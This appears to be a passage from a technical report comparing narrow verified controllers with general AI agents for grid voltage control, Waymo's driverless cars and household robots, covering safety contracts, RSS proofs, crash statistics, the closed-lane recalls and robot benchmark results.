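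A's contract is that it stays online as long as B has been online at every reading so far. A meets this contract because the voltage is at most 432 kV when both plants are online. B has the same contract with A and B swapped. Each plant relies on the other, but the argument isn't circular because each controller only affects later readings. Both plants start online, so the first reading is at most 432 kV and neither disconnects. Both are therefore online for the second reading, and by induction for every one after it.

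Now B's owner lowers its threshold to 430 kV to protect an ageing transformer. A 5 kV disturbance brings the voltage to 431 kV, and B disconnects. That raises the voltage to 439 kV, so A disconnects too, and the voltage reaches 447 kV. A's proof is still valid, but it depends on B staying online. Rechecking the contracts before the change would have exposed the problem, since B would no longer be guaranteed to stay online at 432 kV.

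Contracts, like grid certificates made of parts, reduce maintenance because engineers can replace A's controller without redoing B's proof, as long as the new controller meets the same contract.

Writing such contracts for Spain would require information that grid operators often lack. Albustami and Taha tested 185 disturbances on four model grids, using a method that certifies a disturbance only if it can rule out further disconnections. When they knew the voltage at each plant's protection to within 0.2%, the method certified 110 of them. With measurements only from the transmission side, 98% of plants had too little data, and the method certified no disturbances.

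Companies may also be reluctant to share what they know. The Spanish government committee asked 67 companies and other organisations for permission to publish the data they had supplied, and only one agreed without conditions. Red Eléctrica also could not observe rooftop solar panels individually, which leaves another gap in the data.

### What a general agent could have done

Albustami and Taha report that the expert panel concluded that manual voltage control was too slow to stop the final cascade in the last 38 seconds. A general agent with direct control of the shunt reactors might have acted faster, but so would a simple automatic switch. On three of Albustami and Taha's model grids, the worst cascades disconnected 11, 4 and 17 plants. When they made each plant absorb more reactive power as its own voltage rose, the numbers fell to 2, 0 and 1.

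A general agent might have been more useful in the ten minutes from 12:22 to 12:32. Operators may need 15 to 30 minutes to assess and act in an unfamiliar situation, according to the National Research Council's *Terrorism and the Electric Power Delivery System* (2012). Control-room software typically checks for risks every 5 to 15 minutes, but EPRI found that in one ten-minute period the Spanish operators switched off 17 reactors, connected five lines and twice changed the voltage setting of the direct-current link. With so many changes, a check could be out of date before it finished.

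An agent might have noticed that the measures against oscillation were using up the voltage margin, and looked for remedies outside the usual procedure. EPRI suggests Spain's hydroelectric plants as one possibility. Many had shut down that morning and could start quickly, and the public reports don't explain why the operators didn't use them. The existing emergency plans did not cover a fast rise in voltage, and broad knowledge is most valuable in situations like this, where no plan applies.

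However, a predictor could have given the same warning, and ten minutes is enough time for people to reconnect some reactors or phone a hydroelectric plant. There were also earlier signs. On 22 April the voltage had passed 440 kV at some points in the south-west, and protection systems had disconnected some of the companies connected to the grid. In phone recordings from 28 April that EPRI reviewed, the operators discussed the shortage of voltage control in the south and cited the market's price order as an obstacle to getting more. An agent would have faced the same obstacle unless it had permission to override the market rules, and the operators may have thought they lacked that permission themselves.

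The evidence that an agent would have handled this well is indirect. Leading agents did well on Trashchenkov's benchmark, but it didn't test them on a grid that changed while they worked.

Albustami and Taha provide more direct evidence for a narrow tool. They built a 2,000-node model that reproduces the mechanism of the blackout, and their screening program flagged the cut in renewable output as dangerous before the voltage rose. Screening 74 possible events took 220 seconds on one processor core. The program also flagged 45 of the other 73 events, including all 33 that caused further disconnections in a detailed simulation, so an operator would have had many warnings to sort through. They also designed the program after the blackout, when they knew which mechanism to look for.

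### Changes since the blackout

The panel's recommendations mostly concern ordinary equipment and rules. PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* counts 23, of which 13 address root causes. The main ones for voltage are:

- Wind and solar plants should respond to voltage wherever possible, and change their output more gradually.
- Shunt reactors should switch automatically.
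- Spain should keep its 400 kV network between 380 and 420 kV, the range used elsewhere in Europe.
- Grid operators should check the protection settings of power stations, and investigate unexpected disconnections even when they cause no wider trouble.
- Emergency plans should cover fast changes in voltage as well as falling frequency.

The recommendations are voluntary, but the necessary technology already exists. EPRI notes that some other countries have required inverters to control voltage for decades.

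Spain changed its rules in June 2025 to let renewable plants contribute to voltage control. Red Eléctrica (2026) said in April 2026 that many of the recommended measures were under way, including the new voltage control service. This response was quick compared with the 15 years it took to correct the TCAS reversal fault in Europe, although changing a rule is only the first step towards changing every plant.

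The new service also creates more interactions to check. A plant that controls voltage responds to every voltage change its neighbours cause, which a plant at a fixed power factor does not. If two nearby plants respond too strongly, each can keep counteracting the other's adjustments. Engineers have to set how strongly each plant responds, and may have to change that setting when new plants connect nearby.

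## Driverless cars: one task in an open environment

Nobody can list in advance everything a driverless car might meet on the road. The car has to deal with cyclists, ambulances, fallen cargo and police officers waving it through a red light. It also can't ask the driver ahead how hard they might brake, whereas a grid operator can ask a power company for its protection settings. These unknowns make driving less suited to a narrow controller than it looks, given that it is a single task in which the car only steers, accelerates and brakes.

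People can drive cars themselves, so driving requires an autonomous machine only when the driver's seat is empty. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, gives more than half a million rides a week without a driver. A car at 30 m/s (108 km/h) travels 15 metres in half a second, too fast for someone in a remote office to approve each movement. But remote staff do help cars that run into trouble. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, Sataua (2026) quotes Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT. Reimer calls the cars "highly automated" and says there is a lot of human work behind the scenes.

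### Operating conditions and the safe stop

An automated vehicle's *operational design domain* is the set of conditions in which it is meant to work. California's rules define it by area, type of road, speed, weather, time of day and similar limits. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing to a state regulator, sets out the domain that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved in November 2025. The approved domain covers freeways, city streets, rural roads and car parks within a mapped area, at any speed limit and any hour, in all rain and fog. It excludes driverless operation when snow or ice is widespread on the road. Waymo can also narrow these conditions from day to day, for example by keeping cars away from certain roads in bad weather.

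A car that meets conditions outside its domain must be able to reach a *minimal risk condition*, which usually means pulling over and stopping somewhere safe. This is an example of the fallback that Bengio and colleagues want wherever doing nothing isn't safe.

Driverless cars can also cause trouble by stopping. Waymo's cars shut down during a power outage in San Francisco, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. In July 2026, Jonathan Morrison, the head of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), complained to the industry about driverless cars that blocked ambulances and firefighters, as Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) reported.

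A more basic difficulty is that the fallback starts only if the software detects that something is wrong. Widespread snow is easy to detect, and forecasters usually predict it, but a row of traffic cones that a road crew put out ten minutes ago is much harder to detect. Waymo's approved domain doesn't mention roadworks, so a car that drives into a closed lane may still formally be within its operating conditions.

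### A formal rule for following another car

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS) is an attempt to write down what safe driving means precisely enough to prove things about it. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed it at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance technology. They begin by giving up on a guarantee of no accidents. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, with other cars on every side, can do nothing to stop one of them from hitting it. The specification is therefore that the car must never *cause* an accident, and must allow for reasonable mistakes by others. It is a mathematical reading of the legal duty of care, and it formalises five rules:

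- Do not hit someone from behind.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Right of way is given, not taken.
- Be careful where visibility is limited.
- Avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

The rule about hitting someone from behind requires a safe following distance. In the worst case, the car in front brakes as hard as it can. The car behind keeps accelerating until it reacts, and then brakes more gently. Let v_r and v_f be the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ the rear car's reaction time. Let a_accel be the most the rear car accelerates before reacting, a_min the least it brakes afterwards, and a_max the hardest the front car brakes. The minimum safe gap is:

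d_min = v_r ρ + ½ a_accel ρ² + (v_r + ρ a_accel)² / (2 a_min) − v_f² / (2 a_max)

If the result is negative, the minimum is zero. Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s. The rear car accelerates at up to 2 m/s² during its 0.5-second reaction time, then brakes at 4 m/s². The front car brakes at 8 m/s².

- Before it reacts, the rear car travels 15 + 0.25 = 15.25 m and speeds up to 31 m/s.
- It then needs 31²/8, or about 120.1 m, to stop.
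- The front car stops in 30²/16, or about 56.3 m.

The gap must be at least 15.25 + 120.1 − 56.3, which is about 79 m, or 2.6 seconds of driving. Most of that distance comes from the difference in braking. If the rear car could also count on braking at 8 m/s², 19 m would be enough.

The proof that this prevents rear-end collisions is by induction. A situation is *dangerous* if the gap is less than d_min. The rear car may then accelerate at no more than 2 m/s² during its reaction time, after which it must brake at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If it has stopped, it may not set off until the gap is safe. A collision can happen only after the situation has become dangerous, and when it first becomes dangerous, the gap is still just large enough for the required response to prevent a collision. The car therefore reaches a safe gap or stops without colliding, and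 the same argument applies each time the situation becomes dangerous again.

A driverless car can deal with the vehicles around it one at a time. For each vehicle, the software calculates an upper limit on the car's acceleration, and the car stays within the lowest limit. This works because the rule never requires the car to speed up. If the car had to accelerate whenever another vehicle approached fast from behind, this requirement could conflict with braking for the car in front, and the software would have to consider all the vehicles together.

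### What the proof takes for granted

The guarantee depends on how other people drive. Suppose the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8. It stops in 45 m, and a rear car that started 79 m behind and did only the required minimum would hit it at about 9.5 m/s, or 34 km/h. Assuming harder braking by the front car would prevent this but lengthen every gap. In the extreme case, the rear car treats the car ahead as stationary and the gap grows to 135 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rule out this assumption because traffic couldn't flow normally. They want regulators to choose the values, which would work like the contracts between solar plants, since each driver could rely on the others to stay within them. If every road user followed the rules and the assumptions held, there would be no accidents, an outcome they call utopia.

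Other researchers have checked part of the model by computer. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a version of RSS in KeYmaera X, the successor to the proof checker that Jeannin and colleagues used for ACAS X. It proves that cars do not collide in the longitudinal direction, along the lane. The method then converts the verified model into Python code while preserving the proof, so researchers can run it in a simulator and compare the simulated cars with the model. The proof does not cover lane changes or junctions, although the original RSS paper includes definitions for them.

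The formula also takes the positions and speeds of the cars as given, but these have to come from cameras and other sensors. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues handle sensing errors statistically, and want at least two independent systems to detect every object. If each system misses something dangerous about once in 32,000 hours, and the misses are independent, both will fail in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. Engineers can feasibly check each system against roughly 100,000 hours of recorded driving. But a second sensor doesn't help if the software misinterprets what the sensors correctly detect. A camera and a laser scanner could both detect every cone while the software failed to work out that the cones closed the lane.

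RSS wouldn't catch a robotaxi driving into a closed lane either. If the lane were empty, the robotaxi could drive down it at full speed without breaking the following-distance rule, because there would be no car ahead. RSS would apply once the robotaxi detected a worker or a parked truck. A runtime monitor with a backup controller could enforce RSS on top of almost any driving software, but it would enforce only what RSS specifies.

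### Waymo's learned driver

Waymo's cars use cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with lasers. Waymo's neural networks, trained on driving data, handle much of the scene interpretation and path planning. General models also contribute. In December 2025 Waymo described a vision-language model, trained with the help of Google's Gemini and tuned on Waymo's own driving data, that interprets rare and complicated scenes. In one example, a vehicle is on fire and there is room to drive past it, but a sensible driver would turn round.

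This makes Waymo's system hard to place between the two options. Its knowledge comes partly from a general model, but all it can do is drive a car. In Bengio and colleagues' terms, it has fairly broad intelligence and very narrow affordances. Robot makers are trying a similar combination with generalist models that control arms and hands.

There is no proof that such a system drives safely. Waymo uses a *safety case*, a structured argument backed by test results, to decide whether to release each software version, and then compares its cars' crashes with those of human drivers.

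### The evidence from 271 million miles

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed RSS partly because they distrust mileage as evidence of safety. They put the human rate of fatal accidents at one per million hours of driving and want machines to be a thousand times safer. Testing that directly would take about a billion hours, or 30 billion miles at an average of 30 miles per hour. A system that had one fatal accident per billion hours would still have about a 37% chance of finishing the test without one. They add that any change to the planning software would require restarting the test.

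Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, less than 1% of that distance. But injuries are much more common than deaths, so this is enough to compare injury crashes. Waymo publishes these rates per million miles on its safety page:

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
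| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The Waymo figures come from federally required crash reports and count crashes regardless of fault. The benchmark comes from police records for the same areas. Waymo's analysts give more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, and correct for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that correction, the analysis would still show a reduction in injury crashes, of about 74%.

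The reduction varies widely by type of crash. At human rates, Waymo's cars would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, but they had 15. They had 88 front-to-rear crashes instead of 169, a fall of 48%. That category includes crashes in which another driver hits a Waymo from behind, which careful driving can do much less to prevent.

Independent researchers found a smaller but still large reduction. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police, over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers*, the reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and Austin had a rate 4% higher than that of human drivers on a small sample.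 Waymo's own analysis shows its largest reduction in injury crashes, 90%, in San Francisco. The two studies count different crashes over different periods, but the choice of benchmark also matters in San Francisco, where Waymo's adjusted benchmark is highest, at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles compared with 1.95 in Phoenix.

Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, lists other limits of the IIHS comparison. Half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits below 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, and slower crashes tend to be less severe. The human average also includes drivers who are drunk, tired or distracted, so the study doesn't show how Waymo compares with an attentive driver.

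Reimer objects that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so many of its miles were driven by a system that no longer exists. The RSS paper makes a stronger version of this complaint. Reimer's objection would be more worrying if Waymo's record were getting worse, but the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found in federal data that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling. There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on city streets, but it doesn't extend to freeways, because Waymo's human benchmarks exclude them.

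### Closed lanes on the freeway

Waymo started offering freeway rides in November 2025. Its software engineering director, Pierre Kreitmann, said at the time that roadworks and police activity can be different on freeways, according to Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*. The 2026 timeline below draws on Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Kelety's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026), and Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026).

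| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents in Phoenix, cars drive past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo restricts freeway driving the next day |
| 16–29 June | Waymo updates the software on all its driverless cars, and begins to resume freeway operations on 25 June |
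| 5 November | Three cars enter a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California |
| 6 November | A car in San Francisco tries to get around highway patrol vehicles that are holding back traffic. Waymo narrows its operating conditions to avoid freeway closures |
| 9 November | Three more cars drive into coned-off lanes |
| 11 November | The California DMV bans Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, and Waymo pauses freeway rides in every market |
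| 19 November | Waymo files two recalls |

The DMV called Waymo's cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered places where people were working. The ban stays until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. Its cars still carry passengers on city streets, and the company continues to test with specialists at the wheel on freeways the ban does not cover.

Both recalls cover all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on a remedy when it announced the recall. The other concerns hand signals from police and other emergency workers, and followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions and then something briefly hid the officer from view. Waymo had finished the update for the hand-signal recall on 6 November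 (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*).

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents, so they don't add to its crash counts. A system can therefore have an excellent crash record and still behave in ways that rightly frighten road workers and regulators. Crash statistics only count harm that has happened, and a car that drives fast through a work zone may have avoided harm only because the zone happened to be empty.

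### Narrow systems, learned systems, or both

In its filing on the spring incidents, Waymo said the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both.

The failure to recognise the work zone looks like the brittleness of a learned system, because networks learn from examples and every work zone is a little different. But hand-written rules would probably do worse, because an engineer would have to describe in advance every arrangement of cones, barriers and signs that means a lane is closed.

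Any system that trades one danger against another, including a computed table like the one in ACAS X, could give a hazard the wrong priority. Waymo's flood recall is a clear example. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car on a faster road could detect a flooded lane that might be impassable and slow down without stopping. Better perception wouldn't have fixed this, but a simple rule to stop might have. That rule would also be dangerous, since a car that stops on a fast road for every large puddle will eventually cause a crash.

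People seem to find closed lanes easier than driverless cars do. Elliot Slade, a passenger in a Waymo that drove through a construction zone in May, told CBS News that he saw the construction signs, lights and police in the distance and noticed the car speeding up. The best argument for general knowledge in the driving case is that he needed no special training in road closures, because an ordinary adult knows what roadworks are and why people put out cones.

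The Phoenix case is a weaker argument for a general agent. The cars lacked an estimate of the probability that the lane was closed, and a predictor can supply one. The Phoenix closures were planned, so software could have put them on the map before any car set out. For an unplanned closure, a fast model in the car could estimate the probability from camera images, and a short rule could make the car slow down and leave the lane when the estimate passed a threshold. Engineers could verify the rule, though not the estimate. None of this requires a machine that can send emails or write code, or that pursues any goal beyond the trip.

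Waymo's cars drove into closed lanes even though the company uses a general vision-language model. Waymo hasn't said how the model interpreted the scenes or whether it affected the outcome. Adding a general model to a driving system evidently doesn't guarantee that the system will interpret a row of cones correctly, though broad knowledge may still help.

### Repairs, and the work of adding a city

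Waymo can repair its fleet much faster than airlines could repair TCAS because it owns every car and updates the software remotely. It finished updating the whole fleet 79 days after the first Phoenix incident, while the TCAS reversal fault took over 15 years to fix.

It is hard to know whether a repair to a learned driver has worked. The June update was supposed to improve the recognition of freeway construction zones, give them a higher priority and slow the car down if it might be in one, but eleven cars entered closed freeway lanes between 1 October and the November recall. In December 2025 Waymo also recalled about 3,000 vehicles because cars that had stopped for a school bus could set off again while its lights were still flashing (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). Most of the school bus violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the update meant to prevent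 them, and NHTSA is now investigating whether that update failed. Engineers who change a verified controller can rerun the proof to see whether it still holds, but to check a change to a learned driver they have to rely on tests, simulations and then driving on public roads.

The other quick repair is to restrict the conditions in which the cars operate, but the events of 9 November show its limits. Waymo had tightened its restrictions three days earlier to keep cars away from closures. This works for closures the company knows about, but the car still has to recognise any others itself, which was the original problem.

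Each new city adds work. Before Waymo runs driverless cars in a new area, it studies local driving and law, updates the software and goes through a validation process, although it describes its technology as highly transferable. Its cars also rely on detailed maps made in advance, which go out of date whenever a road changes. In California, the DMV has to approve the larger operating area, and the state's Public Utilities Commission then reviews an updated passenger safety plan. For the expansion that included San Diego and Sacramento, Waymo got the DMV's approval in November 2025 and applied to the commission in January 2026.

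RSS would need less revision, because its proof treats braking and reaction time as variables, and engineers would only have to choose new values. If rain reduced the braking a car could count on to 3 m/s² while the car ahead might still brake at 8 m/s², the safe gap at 30 m/s would grow from 79 m to 119 m. But following distance is a small part of what changes between cities. Waymo now carries passengers in Denver, where it snows, but its published crash comparison comes from cities with almost no snow.

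## Robots in homes and warehouses: generalist policies against task-specific ones

A driverless car does one job in an open environment, but a household robot would have to do hundreds, and every kitchen is different. A general-purpose machine should therefore have its biggest advantage in homes. Researchers have tested this by giving general and task-specific systems the same physical tasks.

A robot arm typically needs a new command 20 to 50 times a second. People can steer one by remote control, or *teleoperate* it, but then every robot needs its own operator. Housework therefore needs autonomy mainly because teleoperating all the robots would take too many people.

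In robotics, a *policy* is a program that turns what a robot senses into its next action. A *specialist* policy does one task and a *generalist* policy does many. Nearly all the specialists in these experiments are neural networks that learned from examples and have no proofs of correct behavior. The comparisons therefore measure what a system gains or loses by being narrow, but not what verification adds.

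### From an instruction to motor commands

Many generalist policies are *vision-language-action models* (VLAs). Engineers take a model that has already learned from images and text on the web and train it further to produce movements. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a recent example from the company Physical Intelligence. It has about 5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. Its inputs are:

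- images from up to four cameras, each with up to six earlier frames
- the angles of the robot's joints
- text giving the whole task ("clean the kitchen") and the next step ("open the fridge door")
- optionally, computer-generated pictures of how the scene should look a few seconds later

A person or a second model supplies the next step. The part of the network that produces movements starts from random numbers and refines them in five passes into a *chunk* of 50 commands, such as target joint angles. For a robot that takes 50 commands a second, a chunk lasts one second. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands, then switches to a new chunk based on fresh images. A simple conventional controller compares each target angle with the measured one and drives the motors, so a narrow controller still handles the fastest part of controlling the robot.

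During training, the network learns to predict the movements that followed each moment in a recording. The recordings come from many kinds of robot and include demonstrations by people, videos of people doing chores, and earlier models' attempts. Many of those attempts went badly, so people label recordings with a quality score from 1 to 5 and mark any mistakes to stop the network from copying bad habits. When the robot is working, its prompt always specifies quality 5 and no mistakes.

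### Pooling data from 22 kinds of robot

Until recently, researchers usually trained a separate model for each robot and task. In *Open X-Embodiment* (2023), O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues pooled more than a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot at 21 institutions. They trained two generalist policies on data from nine of the robot arms and ran 3,600 trials on six robots.

The smaller generalist, RT-1-X, beat the laboratories' own specialists on four of five small datasets. On a robot with plenty of its own data, it succeeded in 73% of trials, compared with 92% for the same network trained only on that robot. RT-2-X, which is over a thousand times larger, nearly matched that specialist at 91%, so RT-1-X was apparently too small to learn so many robots' skills.

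Pooling helped most with skills that appeared only in another robot's data. RT-2-X succeeded at 75.8% of the tasks requiring these skills, compared with 27.3% for a version trained without the pooled data. When O'Neill and colleagues removed the dataset containing the skills, RT-2-X's success rate fell to 42.8%. Pooling made almost no difference with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and surroundings, where the two versions scored 61% and 62%.

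### Generalists and specialists since 2025

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025), from Toyota Research Institute, is one of the most careful comparisons of generalist and task-specific policies. The team trained generalists on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, including demonstrations of more than 500 of its own tasks. It then ran 1,800 blind real-world trials in random order, with 50 for each combination of task, policy and condition.

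The generalist did better overall than specialists trained from scratch, but only after *fine-tuning*, which is extra training on the task in question and made it a specialist too. Its advantage grew in unfamiliar conditions. In simulation, it was clearly better on 3 of 16 tasks under normal conditions and on 10 of 16 under changed conditions. Without fine-tuning, it tied with the specialists in five of eight real-world comparisons and lost the other three, although a data-processing error may have lowered its performance.

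π0.7 did without that last step. Ai and colleagues report that it matched specialists trained by trial and error at making espresso, folding laundry and building boxes, and that it folded the most varied laundry and built boxes faster than they did. But it had learned partly from recordings of those specialists at work, and a version trained without the earlier models' attempts did significantly worse. A company that wants a generalist this good may still have to build the specialists first.

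Ai and colleagues also tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data, using 14 sequences of three to six instructions. It followed far more of the instructions than earlier models did. It folded shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms, although it had no folding data for them, and succeeded 80% of the time. Ten expert operators, who were also folding shirts with those arms for the first time, did about the same (80.6%). The model's success rates often exceeded 90% on familiar tasks and were generally 60–80% on unfamiliar ones.

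Ai and colleagues acknowledge that they can't definitively say which tasks are new to a model trained on so much data. When told to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, the robot finished only part of the job, but it did much better when a person talked it through each step. Physical Intelligence's web post *π0.7* (2026) reports that a long search of the training data turned up two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer.

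Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* measures how much of a task a robot completed, on a scale from 0 to 1. The model scored 0.83 in conditions like those in its training, 0.81 when the scene looked different, 0.76 with new kinds of instruction and 0.70 on new tasks. Its lowest score, 0.54, was for adapting its movements. Google DeepMind released a successor in July 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) reports that the new model can learn to control a new two-armed robot from typically fewer than 200 examples, but gives no success rates.

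Specialists still win some comparisons:

- *Colosseum V2* (2026) compared π0.5, an older model from Physical Intelligence, with ACT, a policy trained only on the benchmark's own tasks. With nothing in the scene changed, ACT succeeded in 29.2% of one-armed trials and 44.5% of two-armed ones, compared with 21.2% and 12.6% for π0.5. The generalist coped better with changes. The two models had different training setups, which may explain part of the gap.
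- *DexJoCo* (2026) tested five models on 11 simulated tasks for robot hands. π0.5 had the highest score, but a far smaller network trained from scratch came close.
- *UniDex-ViTac* (2026) trained ten specialists, one for each object a robot hand had to handle, and then a generalist on their successful attempts. The specialists scored 26 points higher on average. They also had information from the simulator that a real robot wouldn't have, so the gap doesn't come only from specialisation.

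### A general agent in control of the arm

Like Waymo's driving system, a vision-language-action model (VLA) combines broad knowledge with a narrow set of possible actions. The strongest results of 2026 come from a general agent in the full sense. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues, 2026) describes AMP1, software that connects general AI models to robot arms. The model processes camera images, writes and runs code that moves the arm, checks the result and chooses the next step. It gets no demonstrations and no ready-made skills for grasping or placing objects.

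Researchers at Apple tested AMP1 with Claude Opus 5.5 on 12 real-world tasks, nine times each. They ran the same trials with π0.5 and FLUX 3 Action, a policy built on a model that predicts how scenes change. They also used RoboLab-120, a benchmark of 120 simulated tasks.

| | π0.5 | FLUX 3 Action | AMP1 with Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes in 108 real-world trials | 30 | 49 | 104 |
| Average time per success | 62 s | 44 s | 280 s |
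| RoboLab-120, normal instructions | 28.0% | 42.9% | 82.8% |
| RoboLab-120, vague instructions | 15.2% | 28.4% | 79.8% |

The comparison somewhat overstates AMP1's lead, because AMP1 could restart the arm after a collision triggered an automatic stop, while such a stop ended the other policies' trials. Without restarts, AMP1 would still have been well ahead, with 94 successes. Bagherieh and colleagues also didn't test π0.7.

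Much of AMP1's advantage came from improvising. In one trial, it had to put a bowl on a plate, but the bowl lay upside down on a bin and was too wide to grip. AMP1 slid the plate against the bin and pushed the bowl off the edge onto the plate. Ready-made routines for grasping and placing helped the weakest models but lowered the strongest models' scores on RoboLab-120 by up to 7.5 points, partly because a routine would automatically retry a failed grasp without reporting what had gone wrong.

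These results strongly favour general agents on coverage, but speed is a problem. The robot spent 211 of the 280 seconds per success waiting for the model to reason. The model also can't change a movement once it is under way, so it can't catch a slipping glass.

A general model can instead do its reasoning beforehand and write a task-specific program. Bagherieh and colleagues compare AMP1 with ASPIRE, a system in which an AI model writes a program for one task and improves it over repeated attempts. The finished program then runs without further changes by the model. On two tasks in a simulated home, ASPIRE's programs succeeded every time, AMP1 succeeded in 48 of 50 attempts (96%), and programs by human experts succeeded in 54%. ASPIRE's approach is close to using a predictor to design narrow controllers, and here it did at least as well as keeping a general agent in charge. However, the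 comparison covers only two tasks, ASPIRE had practised on them, and nobody formally verified its programs.

### Why warehouses keep specialised machines

Parada writes that most robots are still pre-programmed or teleoperated for narrow, repetitive work. Warehouse operators can arrange their buildings to suit such machines, with standard boxes, fixed routes and fences that keep people out, but families are unlikely to rebuild their kitchens for a robot. Like warehouse operators, grid operators adapt conditions to their machines, keeping enough heavy rotors turning for their fast controllers to work.

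Reliability also matters more when a machine repeats a task all day. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reported that an earlier Physical Intelligence model packed 165 items an hour in a warehouse. If a robot working at that rate succeeded 95% of the time, someone would have to handle about eight failures an hour. At 99%, there would be one about every 36 minutes. The robotics company Generalist reports that its GEN-1 model averages 99% success on simple tasks where earlier models reach 64%, using about an hour of robot data for each result.

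Research benchmarks are weak evidence of whether generalists are ready for this work. According to *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), these benchmarks test how well policies cope with new conditions, not their speed, safety or repeatability. Generalists are usually more sensitive to camera position and objects' starting positions than to lighting or background. A warehouse can bolt the camera down and control where objects start, which would help generalists as well as task-specific policies but also make the generalists' flexibility less valuable.

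Warehouses may use generalist models by fine-tuning them into task-specific ones. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced a service in which customers upload their own data and fine-tune the company's models for each application. The company had no revenue yet in October 2026, according to Dina's *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (2026).

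### What "tidy the kitchen" leaves out

Proving that a robot tidies kitchens correctly would require a precise definition of a tidy kitchen, and an experiment by Ai and colleagues shows why that is hard to write. In their usual clearing-up task, the robot puts rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. In a reversed version, it gets a point for each plate, cup or bowl it throws away. The same final arrangement of objects is a complete failure in one version and a perfect result in the other, so a rule about where objects end up can't determine whether the robot did the right thing without also accounting for what the person wanted.

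Even short instructions leave a lot out. In one set of simulated tasks, when the benchmark's automatic check recorded a failure, AMP1 had usually treated the task as finished. The instructions didn't specify details such as which side of a stove was the front or how far a drawer had to open, and people who reviewed the failures generally found AMP1's reading reasonable. In a real kitchen, the instructions may also not mention that someone is coming back for a half-eaten sandwich or that a loose screw belongs to the dishwasher. Predicting how likely the owner is to be happy with the result would help, but it wouldn't give engineers a property they could prove the robot satisfies.

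Partial specifications are much easier to write. "Never push harder than this limit" and "move slowly when a person is within a metre" apply to every chore, so engineers can write them once. The arm in the Apple trials has a built-in rule of this kind, which stops it when it estimates that an outside force has passed a threshold. Parada describes a Google DeepMind model that can trigger a safe stop when someone comes too close, a key requirement of safety standards for robots that work alongside people.

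### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* can enforce such a rule on any policy, however complicated. Suppose x is the robot's state, u is the command, and the robot moves according to dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u. Engineers choose a function h that is zero or positive when the robot is safe and negative when it isn't. It is a control barrier function if, in every safe state, at least one available command satisfies:

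∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α h(x)

The left side is the rate at which h changes, and α is a positive constant. The inequality lets the safety margin shrink, but more slowly as it approaches zero. A barrier certificate applies to a system with one given controller, whereas a control barrier function identifies which commands are safe, so it works with any controller restricted to those commands.

Suppose a robot moves straight towards a wall at speed u and must stay at least 0.1 m away. At distance d from the wall, h = d − 0.1, and h changes at the rate −u. The inequality becomes u ≤ α(d − 0.1). With α = 2 per second, the speed limit is 1 m/s at a distance of 0.6 m, 0.2 m/s at 0.2 m, and zero at 0.1 m. If the robot always obeys the limit, h is at least h(0)e^(−αt) after t seconds, which never reaches zero, so the robot never comes within 0.1 m of the wall.

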